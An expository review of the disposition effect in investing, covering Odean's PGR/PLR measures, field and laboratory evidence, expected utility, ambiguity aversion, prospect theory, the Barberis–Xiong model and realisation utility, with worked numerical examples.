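# Quantum probability models of ambiguity and the disposition effect in asset trading

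## The disposition effect and the classical theory of choice

The disposition effect is the tendency of investors to sell assets trading above their purchase price more readily than assets trading below it. Suppose an investor bought two shares at €100 each, and one now trades at €120 and the other at €80. She needs cash and must sell one, but has no idea which will do better. Investors in her place tend to sell the share at €120 and keep the other. In countries that tax capital gains, this usually costs them money, since selling at a profit adds to the tax bill and selling at a loss can reduce it. The €100 she paid also has no obvious effect on either share's future price.

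Economists have debated the cause of the disposition effect since the 1980s. The best-known explanation is prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, here usually the purchase price, and take more risks when they are behind. More recently, some researchers have turned to quantum probability, the mathematics physicists use to predict measurements on atoms and particles. They apply it to choices after gains and losses, to investors' dislike of unknown odds and to disagreement among traders about what an asset is worth. They borrow only the mathematics and do not claim that the brain is a quantum device. Because their models drop particular rules of classical probability, judging them requires knowing exactly what those rules are and which facts about trading a model has to fit.

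### Discovery and measurement

The effect came out of an argument over whether small investors are good at picking shares. Kaustia's review *Disposition Effect* describes a study by Schlarbaum, Lewellen and Lease of 2,500 customers of a US brokerage firm from 1964 to 1970. They looked at completed trades, in which a customer bought shares and later sold them. About 60 per cent of these trades made money, and the customers appeared to beat the market by 5 per cent a year. The researchers credited this to skill.

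Hersh Shefrin and Meir Statman doubted that investors' returns on completed trades showed skill in picking shares, and gave the disposition effect its name in *The Disposition to Sell Winners Too Early and Ride Losers Too Long* (1985). The returns left out every share that customers had bought and not sold. If people sell their winners and keep their losers, their completed trades will look good however badly they choose. Shefrin and Statman also tested whether taxes explained the pattern. In the United States at the time, gains received long-term tax status after six months, so a tax-minded investor would sell losers before that date and winners after it. But brokerage records showed the same split of about 60 to 40 between profitable and unprofitable sales at every holding period. Mutual fund investors also withdrew more money in good months for the stock market than in poor ones. The evidence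 was only suggestive, and George Constantinides, who discussed the paper at the time, judged that it could not distinguish between a rational and a behavioural account.

Mardyla (2011), in *Disposing of the Disposition Effect*, objects that "too early" and "too long" have no fixed meaning, because investors differ in wealth and purchase price, and no theory supplies a correct moment to sell. The objection is fair, but it applies more to this wording than to measurements of the effect, which only compare how readily people sell winners and losers.

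Terrance Odean devised the standard comparison in 1998. He had the trading records of 10,000 accounts at a US discount broker from 1987 to 1993. His method looks only at days on which an investor sells something. On such a day it puts every share in her portfolio into one of four groups. A share she sells above its average purchase price is a realised gain, and one she sells at or below it is a realised loss. Those she keeps are paper gains and paper losses by the same test. Odean then added up the counts over all accounts and days and formed two ratios:

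proportion of gains realised (PGR) = realised gains ÷ (realised gains + paper gains)

proportion of losses realised (PLR) = realised losses ÷ (realised losses + paper losses)

For example, an investor holds five shares, A to E. One day in March, A, B and C are trading above their purchase prices and D and E below theirs, and she sells A. By one day in June, C has also fallen below its purchase price, and she sells D.

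| Day | Sells | Realised gains | Paper gains | Realised losses | Paper losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | A | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| June | D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Her PGR is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 and her PLR is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.20. She sold one winner and one loser, so counting her sales alone would show no preference. But she had five chances to sell a loser and only four to sell a winner, and the ratios account for that difference. They also correct for booms, when nearly all the stocks people sell are winners because nearly all the stocks they own are winners.

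Barberis and Xiong (2009) report in *What Drives the Disposition Effect?* that Odean found a proportion of gains realized (PGR) of 0.148 and a proportion of losses realized (PLR) of 0.098. The investors he studied were about one and a half times as likely to sell a given winner as a given loser. In December, near the end of the tax year, PLR exceeded PGR.

The two ratios have known weaknesses. Both shrink as portfolios grow, because an investor who sells one of twenty holdings realises only a small share of the available gains or losses, so their levels are hard to compare across groups of investors. They also leave out days without a sale, though this seems to matter fairly little. In *The Portfolio-Driven Disposition Effect*, Engelberg, Henriksson and Williams (2018) used records of about 78,000 US households from 1991 to 1996 to calculate the chance of selling a given share with and without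 those days. On days with a sale, it was 22 per cent for winners and 16 per cent for losers, which made winners 37 per cent likelier to be sold. Over all days, it was 0.29 per cent for winners and 0.22 per cent for losers, a difference of 32 per cent.

Order types are another possible source of bias. A limit order to sell above today's price goes through only if the price rises, so it is recorded as the sale of a share that went up. In *Retail Investors’ Disposition Effect and Order Choices*, De Winne, Palan and Luong (2026) concluded from a laboratory experiment that limit orders may somewhat bias the usual measures, but that the measures remain informative.

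More fundamentally, trading records do not show what an investor believed when she sold. Martin Weber and Colin Camerer got around this in *The disposition effect in securities trading* (1998) with a laboratory market, where subjects traded six invented shares over 14 rounds. Prices followed trends, and the subjects knew the probabilities that governed price changes, so they could infer that a share that had risen was more likely to have an upward trend. They should therefore have kept winners and sold losers, but they did the reverse. By Kaustia's summary, they were about 50 per cent more likely to realise a gain than a loss, which is close to Odean's figure from field data.

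In another version of the experiment, the computer sold all shares automatically after each round, and subjects could then buy back whatever they wanted. The disposition effect fell sharply. Anyone who holds a loser because they expect a rebound should buy it straight back, but many subjects did not. A good part of the reluctance to sell losers therefore seems to come from having to sell at a loss rather than from a forecast that the price will recover.

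### How widespread it is, and when it reverses

Later studies found the effect in most places where economists had good records. Using data on every stock market investor in Finland, Grinblatt and Keloharju found that the odds of selling a share at a moderate loss were roughly half those of selling at a gain, for both households and institutions. Investors on the Taiwan Stock Exchange between 1994 and 1999 were about twice as likely to realise a gain as a loss. Professional futures traders in Chicago held losing positions longer than winning ones. Homeowners, and executives with stock options, behave similarly.

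Experience weakens the disposition effect slowly. Kaustia cites an estimate by Seru, Shumway and Stoffman that ten years of trading lowers the ratio of gains to losses realised by 30 percentage points, which still leaves the median investor almost twice as likely to realise a gain as a loss. Part of the apparent learning arises because the worst-affected investors stop trading.

Not all investors show the disposition effect, however. In a study by Dhar and Zhu, about a fifth of individual investors realised losses more readily than gains. *Irrational beliefs may drive the disposition effect* (2025) reports an experiment with 237 financial professionals, of whom 34 per cent showed the effect. A model in which every investor is prone to the effect is therefore wrong about a sizeable minority of individual investors, and perhaps about most professionals.

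Studies of fund managers differ even on the direction of the average effect. Kaustia reports work by Frazzini on US mutual funds from 1980 to 2003, in which the average fund was about 20 per cent more likely to realise gains than losses. *The Prevalence of the Disposition Effect in Mutual Funds' Trades* finds that US equity funds on average prefer to realise losses, although a substantial fraction show the disposition effect. Both studies find that funds differ widely.

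The disposition effect reverses more cleanly when private investors own shares in a fund. *Looking for Someone to Blame* presents trading data in which the same kind of investor holds on to losing stocks but readily sells losing mutual funds. The paper's proposed explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a good opinion of oneself alongside evidence of a bad decision. Investors can blame a fund's manager for its losses, but a losing stock is their own mistake. In an accompanying experiment, increasing subjects' dissonance strengthened both patterns, and reminding them more forcefully that they had delegated the decision strengthened the reversal in funds.

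The finding that seems hardest for simple theories to explain is that the disposition effect depends on the rest of the portfolio. Engelberg and colleagues split their data by whether an investor's other shares were, taken together, in profit or in loss. Investors were 93 per cent more likely to sell a winner than a loser when their other shares were in loss, but only 6 per cent more likely when the others were in profit, as they were in 64 per cent of observations. Most of the difference came from winners, since the chance of selling a loser barely changed. Engelberg and colleagues suggest that people with paper losses elsewhere make up for them by cashing in a gain. Whatever the reason, no model, quantum or classical, can produce this result if the investor attends only to the gain or loss on a single share.

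The state of the market matters too, probably for related reasons. *Do Short Exposure and Systematic Risk Exposure Drive Asymmetries in the Disposition Effect?* (Mazzucchelli, Zanotti and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Bernard and colleagues that found a markedly stronger effect in busts than in booms, when more portfolios are presumably at a loss. The paper's own data cover about 4,600 Italian private investors between 2010 and 2018, and in particular some 700,000 trades in exchange-traded funds linked to the main Italian share index. Some of these funds gain when the index rises and others when it falls. When each position was considered separately, investors showed a weaker disposition effect on bets that the index would fall. Among portfolios in profit, the effect was stronger on those bets.

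The disposition effect also varies with an investor's past results. The Evidence-Based Investor, an investment news site, describes a 2025 paper by Yeung and colleagues on 189,530 Chinese private investors during the boom and bust of 2013 to 2016. Past losses strengthened the effect by around 10 per cent, and past gains weakened it by about as much.

### Neighbouring ideas and rational explanations

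Investors sell winners more readily than losers, but the evidence that they hate selling at a loss is mixed. Ben-David and Hirshleifer (2011), in *Are Investors Really Reluctant to Realize their Losses?*, plotted the probability of a sale against the size of the profit or loss and found a V shape. Investors were more likely to sell as the price moved away from what they had paid, in either direction, and over short holding periods they sold big losers much more often than small ones. There was little sign of a jump at zero profit, though Kaustia (2010), as summarised by Mardyla, did find one. If the V is right, PGR can exceed PLR because the V is steeper on the profit side, even if investors have no particular aversion to selling below the purchase price.

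Loss aversion is distinct from the disposition effect. It means that people are more sensitive to a loss than to a gain of the same size. For example, many people refuse an even bet to win $110 or lose $100. Loss aversion describes how people weigh future gambles, so even someone who owns no shares can be loss-averse. It does not by itself determine which of two holdings an investor will sell.

The wish to break even could explain one half of the disposition effect, the holding of losers, because an investor who wants her money back will wait for them to recover. But it gives her no reason to sell a winner. It can also affect behaviour other than the choice of what to sell. Coval and Shumway found that bond futures traders in Chicago who had lost money in the morning took greater risks in the afternoon than colleagues who had made money. People sometimes take more risk after a win instead,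 as gamblers do when they feel they are playing with the casino's money. An investor who felt this way would keep her winner or buy more of it, the opposite of the disposition effect.

Investors can also have good reasons to sell a share that has gone up, and Odean tested the main ones. The winners they sold returned 3.4 percentage points more over the following year than the losers they kept, so they do not seem to have sold winners because they knew the shares were about to fall. Taxes give investors a reason to sell losers rather than winners all year, but affect their trading mainly in December.

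Rebalancing is a more plausible explanation, but it doesn't fit the evidence well. When a share doubles, it takes up more of the portfolio, so a prudent investor might sell part of the holding. The effect remained strong, however, when Odean counted only sales of an investor's entire holding of a stock. Barberis and Xiong add that if rebalancing were the cause, sophisticated investors should show the effect most, but they show it least. Engelberg and colleagues also found evidence against rebalancing as the cause of their portfolio result. It was stronger among complete sales, and investors who sold a winner while the rest of the portfolio was at a loss were less likely to reinvest the money.

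The remaining explanation is that investors believe prices tend to reverse, so that winners will fall and losers will recover. Mardyla notes that no formal model is built on this belief and that there is little justification for holding it, but also that there is no clear evidence that investors do not hold it. Weber and Camerer's results with automatic sales are evidence against this belief as a full explanation.

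### Expected utility

The classical theory of choice gives the standard against which the disposition effect looks like a mistake. Its core is expected utility. Suppose a person with wealth W faces a gamble that adds x with probability p and y with probability q, where p + q = 1. She has a utility function U, which assigns a number to each level of wealth according to how much she values it, and she ranks gambles by

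p × U(W + x) + q × U(W + y).

Say that our investor would have €100,000 in all if she sold a large holding today. If she keeps it for another year, she will end up with €144,000 or €64,000, with equal chances. Let her utility U be the square root of her wealth in thousands of euros. Selling gives a utility of √100 = 10, and holding gives an expected utility of ½ × 12 + ½ × 8 = 10. She is indifferent, although holding would leave her with €104,000 on average. Economists call this risk aversion, and it comes from the shape of U, since each extra euro adds a little less utility than the one before.

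The price she paid does not enter the calculation. Taxes aside, she compares the same final sums whether she bought at half of today's price or at twice that price, so she should reach the same decision. As Mardyla puts it, nothing in expected utility theory would make an investor's attitude to risk change around the purchase price. An expected-utility investor may still sell a winner for any of the reasons that Odean tested, but not simply because it trades above what she paid.

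### Unknown odds

The example took the even chances as given, but investors in a market are not told the probabilities. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to such cases. He showed that if a person's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, she behaves as if she had assigned one definite probability to every event and then maximised expected utility. In this theory, called subjective expected utility, the probabilities are her own degrees of belief, so two investors can disagree about them and both be consistent.

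Savage's theory thus leaves out the distinction between risk and ambiguity, which many people feel is important. Risk is uncertainty with known probabilities, while ambiguity is uncertainty with probabilities that are unknown or not settled in the decision-maker's mind. Suppose a bank offers three notes, each of which pays either €200 or nothing. The coin note pays if a fair coin lands heads, the approval note pays if a regulator approves a new drug, and the refusal note pays if the regulator turns it down. Analysts put the chance of approval anywhere between 30 and 70 per cent.

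Many people would rather own the coin note than either the approval note or the refusal note. Subjective expected utility does not allow both preferences. Let p be the investor's probability of approval. If she prefers the coin note to the approval note, p must be less than one half. If she prefers it to the refusal note, 1 − p must be less than one half, so p must be more than one half. No single probability satisfies both conditions. This preference for known odds over unknown ones is called ambiguity aversion, and Daniel Ellsberg made it famous in 1961 with bets on urns of coloured balls.

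Ordinary shares resemble the approval note more than the coin note, so ambiguity may play a part in the disposition effect. One hint, from Kaustia's review, is that the effect is stronger in shares that are harder to value, such as those of small companies with volatile prices and few institutional owners. But these shares are also riskier in the ordinary sense and attract less experienced traders, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of ambiguity from those of risk and inexperience.

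### Updating, total probability and the sure-thing principle

A classical investor revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Let H be a hypothesis and E some new evidence. Then

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E).

Suppose a share is either strong, with a 60 per cent chance of rising in any month, or weak, with a 40 per cent chance, and an investor first thinks the two are equally likely. After one monthly rise, her probability that the share is strong becomes 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. After a fall, it becomes 0.4. She should therefore think better of a share that has risen and worse of one that has fallen. The subjects in Weber and Camerer's market, who tended to sell shares that had risen and keep those that had fallen, were therefore making an error and not just expressing a taste.

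One possible explanation is that investors update their beliefs too little. If a share's price rises and an investor raises her estimate of its value by less, the share looks expensive to her and she sells. If the price falls and she lowers her estimate by less, the share looks cheap and she keeps it. *Irrational beliefs may drive the disposition effect* gives this as the main explanation for the professionals who showed the pattern. Updating too little is a mistake in applying classical probability, and a researcher can describe it without replacing classical probability.

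The quantity P(E) in Bayes' rule comes from the law of total probability, the rule that an event's probability is the average of its conditional probabilities, weighted by the probabilities of the conditions. After the first rise, the investor's probability of another rise next month is

P(rise) = P(strong) × P(rise given strong) + P(weak) × P(rise given weak) = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

The result is a weighted average, so it cannot lie outside the range of the conditional probabilities, here 0.4 to 0.6. Quantum probability loosens this restriction.

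A similar averaging argument lies behind the sure-thing principle, one of Savage's conditions: if you would prefer an act whichever way an event turns out, you should prefer it before you know the outcome. Savage's example was a businessman considering buying a property shortly before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy now. In expected-utility terms, the value of buying before the election is the average of its values after each result, weighted by the chances of those results, and the same goes for not buying. If buying has the higher value after either result, it also has the higher average. The argument assumes that his purchase doesn't affect who wins.

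Researchers often test these rules on groups of people rather than on one person's stated beliefs, which requires an extra assumption. Suppose that 70 per cent of investors buy a share after good company results and 60 per cent buy after poor ones. If each investor who has not yet seen the results acts as she would after one result or the other, with the chances of the results as weights, then between 60 and 70 per cent of these waiting investors should buy. The law of total probability does not guarantee this by itself, because it only relates probabilities that belong to the same situation, and an investor waiting for news is in a different situation from one who has received it. If only 40 per cent of the waiting investors bought, a critic of classical probability could say that the law had failed. A defender could answer that people think differently while they wait, perhaps because they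 do not yet have a reason to buy, and that the law never applied across the two groups.

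## Classical explanations: prospect theory, realised gains and ambiguity

Most economists who have tried to explain the disposition effect have kept the standard rules of probability and changed their assumptions about investors' preferences. Their main tool is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. It was meant to describe how people actually choose when they face risk.

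### Prospect theory

Where expected utility attaches a number to each level of wealth, prospect theory attaches one to each gain or loss, counted from the reference point. Take a gamble that pays x with probability p and y with probability q, where one payment is a gain, the other is a loss, and either may be zero. Its worth to the person is

π(p) × v(x) + π(q) × v(y),

where v is the value function and π the probability weighting function. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman proposed a formula for v and estimated its numbers from experiments. A gain of G has the value

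v(G) = G^0.88,

and a loss of L has the value

v(−L) = −2.25 × L^0.88.

Because the exponent 0.88 is below one, each extra pound of gain adds a little less value than the one before. People therefore tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain, and typically prefer a certain £100 to an even chance of £200 or nothing. The second £100 lost also hurts less than the first, so people typically prefer an even chance of losing £200 or nothing to a certain loss of £100. The multiplier 2.25 represents loss aversion, so a gain of £10 has a value of 7.6 and a loss of £10 has a value of −17.1.

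The weighting function replaces each probability with a decision weight. It mainly overweights small probabilities, which helps to explain why the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance. The weights need not add up to one, though the underlying probabilities still obey the classical rules. Barberis and Xiong leave weighting out of their analysis of the disposition effect, arguing that it matters most for assets with a small chance of a very large gain or loss, which most shares do not have. They also cite Hens and Vlcek, who included weighting in a simpler model and found that it made little difference to whether an investor who had chosen to buy a share would show the effect.

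### The usual argument

An investor bought a share at £50 and uses that price as her reference point. Over the next period the price will rise or fall by £10 with equal probability, and then she will sell.

If the share now trades at £40, selling means a certain loss of £10, which she values at −17.1. If she holds, the price is equally likely to return to £50 or fall to £30, a loss of £20. The value of holding is ½ × 0 + ½ × (−31.4) = −15.7. This is higher than the value of selling, so she keeps the losing share.

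If the share trades at £60, selling gives a certain gain of £10, worth 7.6. Holding gives an even chance of a £20 gain or no gain, worth ½ × 14.0 + ½ × 0 = 7.0, so she sells the winner. The two choices together are the disposition effect, which researchers explained in roughly this way for more than twenty years, usually without the numbers.

The preference for selling the winner is weak, however. The investor would swap the gamble for a certain gain of £9.10, only 90p less than the gamble's average payoff. If the chance of a rise were 55 per cent instead of 50, she would keep the share.

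### Why the argument can fail

The calculation assumes that the investor already owns the share and does not explain why she bought it. At £50, an even chance of gaining or losing £10 has a value of ½ × 7.6 − ½ × 17.1 = −4.7, so an investor with these preferences would not have bought the share.

Suppose she looks two periods ahead and judges only her final profit. She will buy the share only if she puts the chance of a rise in each period above 60 per cent. Even at 60 per cent, holding the share at £60 is worth 0.6 × 14.0 = 8.4, more than the 7.6 from selling. Holding it at £40 is worth 0.4 × (−31.4) = −12.6, which is better than the −17.1 from selling. She therefore keeps the share whether it has gone up or down, so the disposition effect disappears.

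Kaustia, in *Prospect Theory and the Disposition Effect*, gets the same answer for a more realistic share, with an average yearly return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 25 per cent. With the 1992 parameters, the share is worth buying. After a 2 per cent rise, holding has a value of 5.2 and selling 1.8. After a 2 per cent fall, the values are 1.5 and −4.1, so holding is better in both cases. When he varied the preferences and the share's prospects over a wide range, the investor sold at a gain of up to 30 per cent only if an exponent was below 0.7 or loss aversion was below 1.6.

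These examples use a fixed holding. If the investor can choose how many shares to own, prospect theory can produce the opposite of the disposition effect, as Barberis and Xiong showed in a 2006 version of their paper. Suppose an investor buys one share at $50, and each period its price is equally likely to rise by $10 or fall by $5. If the price rises to $60, she increases her holding to about two shares. A $5 fall would then lose her 2 × $5 = $10, cancelling her earlier gain. If the price instead falls to $45, she cuts her holding to about half a share. A $10 rise would then earn her ½ × $10 = $5, cancelling her earlier loss. So she buys after a gain and sells after a loss.

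Both halves of this behaviour follow from the shape of the value function. The function curves only slightly over gains, so after a gain the investor is nearly indifferent to risk and increases her bet up to the point where a bad result would leave her with an overall loss. After a loss she gambles enough to have a chance of breaking even, but has little reason to go further because gains beyond that point add much less value. She gambles more after a gain because, being loss-averse, she buys only if the possible rise is larger than the possible fall, so the profit she can gamble with is larger than the loss she would have to recover.

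### The Barberis–Xiong model

In the published paper, Barberis and Xiong turn this reasoning into a full binomial model, in which a share's price at each step rises by one fixed percentage or falls by another, with equal chances. The investor has $40 to lose on each stock, can borrow at no interest, and may change her holding at every step. She judges her profit once, at the end of the year, with the 1992 value function. Barberis and Xiong solved for her best strategy exactly. If she buys at all, she trades so that she finishes the year with either nothing or more than she started with.

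In the two-step example, the share costs $40 and has an expected return of 10 per cent a year. It rises by 25 per cent or falls by 15 per cent at each step. The investor starts with 4.0 shares and moves to 5.05 after a rise or 3.06 after a fall. She gains about $103 after two rises and about $1.60 after one rise and one fall, but loses the whole $40 after two falls.

Barberis and Xiong then simulated 10,000 such investors, each with four stocks, and applied Odean's measure. The selected results below give the proportion of gains realised (PGR), then the proportion of losses realised (PLR). The disposition effect is present when PGR is larger, and a dash means the investors never bought.

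| Expected yearly return | 2 steps a year | 4 steps a year | 12 steps a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | – | – | 0.55 / 0.51 |
| 5% | – | – | 0.59 / 0.45 |
| 7% | – | 0.70 / 0.25 | 0.57 / 0.49 |
| 9% | – | 0.43 / 0.70 | 0.46 / 0.61 |
| 11% | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 0.70 | 0.37 / 0.68 |
| 13% | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.28 / 0.77 | 0.25 / 0.78 |

The disposition effect appears when the expected return is low and the investor trades often. With many trading periods before the year-end, each one matters less to the final result, so loss aversion deters her less at the start and she will buy a share with only a modest expected return. After a gain, that return is too low to justify a large position, and the value function's slight concavity over gains is enough to make her sell. If the expected return is higher, she keeps gambling after a gain.

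The result does not depend on the binomial steps. When Barberis and Xiong let returns vary continuously in a two-period model, the disposition effect appeared for some shares but not for many others. Lowering loss aversion made the effect rarer, because the investor borrowed more at the start and had to cut back after a fall. Lowering the exponent made it more common, and in the two-step example it appeared once the exponent fell below 0.77. The effect could also appear if a share offered a high chance of a small gain and a small chance of a large loss, but individual shares tend to have the opposite profile.

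The model's investors borrow heavily and adjust their holdings a little at a time, while real investors seldom borrow and more often sell everything. These differences are reasons to doubt the model's exact numbers, but the objection to the usual argument still holds, because it depends only on the need to explain why a loss-averse person bought the share.

### Utility from realised gains

Barberis and Xiong addressed this problem with an alternative model in which the investor feels a gain or loss only when she sells. If she buys two shares at $40 each and sells them at $50, she gets the value of a $20 gain at the sale, while a paper gain gives her nothing until she sells. Economists call this realisation utility. Shefrin and Statman had made a similar assumption in their 1985 paper, and Barberis and Xiong's analysis showed how much the earlier explanation depended on it.

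Realisation utility lets an investor split a profit into parts, which have a higher total value than the whole under the value function. One gain of £20 has a value of 14.0, while two separate gains of £10 have a value of 7.6 each, or 15.2 together. An investor who is ahead therefore has a reason to sell part of her holding now and the rest later. Splitting a loss lowers its value, from −31.4 for one loss of £20 to −34.1 for two losses of £10, so she would rather put off a loss and take it all at once.

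The next table compares the two versions for a year with two steps. Each entry gives the number of shares held at the start, after a rise and after a fall.

| Expected yearly return | Utility from the year's profit | Utility from realised gains and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | does not buy | 3.4, 2.6, 3.4 |
| 10% | 4.0, 5.1, 3.1 | 3.6, 2.8, 3.6 |
| 11% | 4.3, 5.7, 3.0 | 3.7, 3.0, 3.7 |
| 12% | 4.6, 6.5, 3.0 | 3.8, 5.5, 3.8 |
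| 13% | 4.9, 7.4, 3.0 | 4.0, 6.0, 4.0 |

With realisation utility, the investor sells some shares after a rise and none after a fall if the expected return is between 9 and 11 per cent. At 12 per cent and above, the expected return again outweighs the pleasure of selling at a gain, and she buys more shares after a rise. Realisation utility therefore makes the disposition effect more likely but does not guarantee it.

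The idea that selling itself brings investors pleasure or pain is also a large departure from standard finance, in which a $20 gain is worth the same whether or not the owner has sold. Some independent evidence suggests that investors do treat realised and unrealised gains differently. Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026), in *Disposed to Be Overconfident*, propose that people judge their investment skill by their realised results and neglect the performance of the whole portfolio. Among customers of a Dutch bank and subjects in experiments, those who sold more often at a gain were overconfident about their ability. This evidence concerns investors' beliefs about themselves, though, and does not show that they get pleasure or pain from a sale. Ben-David and Hirshleifer, who found the V-shaped pattern of sales, saw no clear indication that realisation preference helps to explain trading, but thought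 that trading on beliefs might.

### How selling varies with the size of the gain

Total counts of gains and losses cannot separate these explanations very well, because many different selling patterns make PGR larger than PLR. Kaustia therefore looked at how the likelihood of selling varies with the size of the gain or loss. He had calculated that prospect theory with the usual parameter values gives an investor no reason to sell at a gain of 30 per cent or less. But she might have to sell something because she needs cash, and would then pick the share whose sale reduces her prospect-theory value the least. In that case, the theory predicts that she is most likely to sell a share trading within about one per cent of its purchase price, and that the likelihood falls as the price moves away in either direction, faster for losses than for gains.

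Kaustia tested this on the trades of all Finnish households between 1995 and May 2000. Of his 3.87 million observations, about 889,000 were sales and the rest were shares that an investor kept on a day when she sold something else. He grouped them by gain or loss into bands as narrow as two percentage points and estimated the chance of a sale in each band, controlling for recent returns, volatility, portfolio size and month.

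The chance of a sale jumped at the purchase price but did not peak there. It stayed roughly level over a wide range of losses and was level or rising over a wide range of gains. For holding periods from five days to a year, the largest drop between neighbouring bands of return came exactly at zero in 19 cases out of 23. The jump did not move upwards with time, as it would have if investors had raised their reference point in line with interest rates. The reluctance to realise losses weakened with longer holding periods but was still measurable after three years. Only very large gains, of 70 or 100 per cent and more, made a sale less likely, perhaps because of the tax due on them.

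He also tested the idea that investors sell when they need cash and use prospect value to choose which share to sell. Investors who hold shares in only one company have no such choice, so under this idea their sales should not favour gains. But among sales within 5 per cent of the purchase price, 65.2 per cent of theirs were gains, against 65.0 per cent for investors with shares in several companies. Gains were over-represented in both groups, since only about 52 per cent of the positions available for sale were gains.

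The data are also evidence against some rivals of prospect theory. Finnish households were less willing to sell losing shares that had recently beaten the market than losing shares that had recently done badly, whereas investors who expect prices to reverse should do the opposite. The jump in selling came at the purchase price itself, but investors who buy with a target price should set it above what they paid. They should also revise the target after large price swings, yet investors were about as reluctant to sell losers after large swings as after small ones.

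Kaustia leans towards a psychological explanation, in which people put off selling a loser because the sale would prove that they had made a mistake. He adds that his tests could not have refuted this explanation, so they support it only weakly. Ben-David and Hirshleifer's V-shaped curve has little sign of the jump, but in both their curve and Kaustia's the chance of selling a winner does not decline as a moderate gain grows, which is the result that matters most for prospect theory.

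### Ambiguity as the cause

In all these models, the investor knows the probabilities. One way to add ambiguity is to treat the probability of a rise as uncertain. Izhakian (2017), in *Expected utility with uncertain probabilities theory*, defines a person's attitude to ambiguity as her attitude to a wider spread of possible probabilities with the same average. Suppose one share has a 50 per cent chance of rising, and another has a chance of either 30 or 70 per cent, each equally likely. The average is 50 per cent for both, but an ambiguity-averse investor prefers the first share.

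She behaves as if its chance of rising were below one half. The more she dislikes the spread, the lower the probability she perceives, just as a more risk-averse person has a lower certainty equivalent for a gamble. For instance, if she averages the square roots of the two probabilities, she gets 0.692, and squaring that gives a perceived probability of 47.9 per cent. An investor who likes ambiguity perceives a probability above one half.

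*Does ambiguity drive the disposition effect* (2025) puts this theory into the Barberis–Xiong model and derives threshold values of the perceived probability at which the disposition effect appears. For the £50 share, selling at £60 gives 7.6 and holding gives 14.0 times the perceived probability of a rise, so the investor sells if that probability is below 54.3 per cent. At £40, she holds if it is above 45.7 per cent. An investor whose perceived probability lies between these two thresholds, such as the one with 47.9 per cent, therefore sells the winner and keeps the loser. Below that range she sells both, and above it she keeps both.

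In this simple case, the investor still needs a perceived probability of at least 60 per cent to buy the share, and with a probability that high she will not sell it after a rise. Ambiguity could cause the disposition effect here only if her perceived probability dropped after the purchase, or if her attitude to ambiguity depended on whether she was ahead or behind. *Does ambiguity drive the disposition effect* reports that the effect appears in the larger model when utility comes from the difference between wealth at the end of the year and the initial reference level. This is close to the yearly version in which Barberis and Xiong often found the reverse. The paper confirms the result with numerical examples rather than trading data, so it shows only that ambiguity could produce the disposition effect.

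Some evidence suggests that attitudes to ambiguity vary with circumstances. Brenner and Izhakian (2018) found that ambiguity affects stock market returns, and that investors are averse to it or drawn to it depending on how likely they think favourable returns are. Experiments outside finance often find that people avoid ambiguity when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. If investors behave the same way when trading, they will sell winners to avoid ambiguity and keep losers because they welcome it. Iwaki and Yoshikawa (2021), in *The Disposition Effect under the Reference Dependent Smooth Model of Ambiguity*, built a model on attitudes of this kind. In their numerical examples, the disposition effect was stronger if utility came from realised gains and losses.

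### An experiment with financial professionals

*Irrational beliefs may drive the disposition effect* tested the ambiguity explanation directly by measuring each participant's beliefs, attitudes to risk and ambiguity, and selling decisions. The participants were financial professionals from an international research panel who took part online in early 2021. The abstract reports 237 participants, but the two treatment groups, of 137 and 110, add up to 247.

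Each participant owned an asset worth €16, which went up or down by €8 in each of two periods, so it ended at €32, €16 or €0. The asset was either good, with a three in four chance of rising each time, or bad, with a one in four chance. Participants did not know which type they had. In the risk treatment, they knew that the computer drew the asset from a set of five good and five bad ones. In the ambiguity treatment, the set also had ten assets, but they did not know how many were good.

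Even the risk treatment involved compound risk, with one layer of chance for the type of asset and another for its price given the type. People sometimes dislike compound risk much as they dislike ambiguity. Comparing the two treatments shows whether unknown odds have an additional effect.

Participants then decided whether they would sell or keep the asset if it had risen to €24, and if it had fallen to €8. Starting from even odds, a rise should raise the probability of a good asset to 75 per cent, and a fall should lower it to 25 per cent. The probability that the price rises next is then 62.5 per cent after a rise and 37.5 per cent after a fall, which gives average final values of €26 and €6. The researchers offered to buy the asset at these prices. Anyone who sold at €26 and kept at €6 showed the disposition effect.

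An investor with correct beliefs who was neutral towards risk and ambiguity would be indifferent in both cases, so any systematic pattern had to come from her beliefs or her tastes. Suppose, for example, that she updates too little and puts the probability of a good asset at 60 per cent after a rise and 40 per cent after a fall. After a rise, a good asset is worth €28 on average and a bad one €20, so she values hers at 0.6 × 28 + 0.4 × 20 = €24.80 and sells for €26. After a fall, the average values are €12 and €4, so she values hers at 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 4 = €7.20 and refuses €6.

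Tastes can have the same result, but only if they change between the two cases. The researchers described these tastes with the smooth model of ambiguity, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005. It calculates the asset's expected utility for each type, passes each result through a second function φ and averages the outputs using the probabilities of the types. If φ flattens out, as a square root does, the person dislikes not knowing the type. With correct beliefs and the average money values above, a square root gives €25.87 after a rise and €5.60 after a fall, so she sells both times. To show the disposition effect, she would have to dislike this uncertainty after a rise and like it after a fall.

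The researchers measured these attitudes separately from beliefs. They asked each participant what known probability of winning €20 she found as good as winning €20 if the asset rose, and then asked the same for a fall. The asset must either rise or fall, so the two answers add up to 100 per cent for someone neutral towards ambiguity and compound risk. A total below 100, such as 45 plus 45, indicates aversion, and a total above 100 indicates a liking. After correcting for these attitudes, the researchers estimated her beliefs about the type of asset. They worked out her attitude to risk from the sure sums she would accept in place of the asset.

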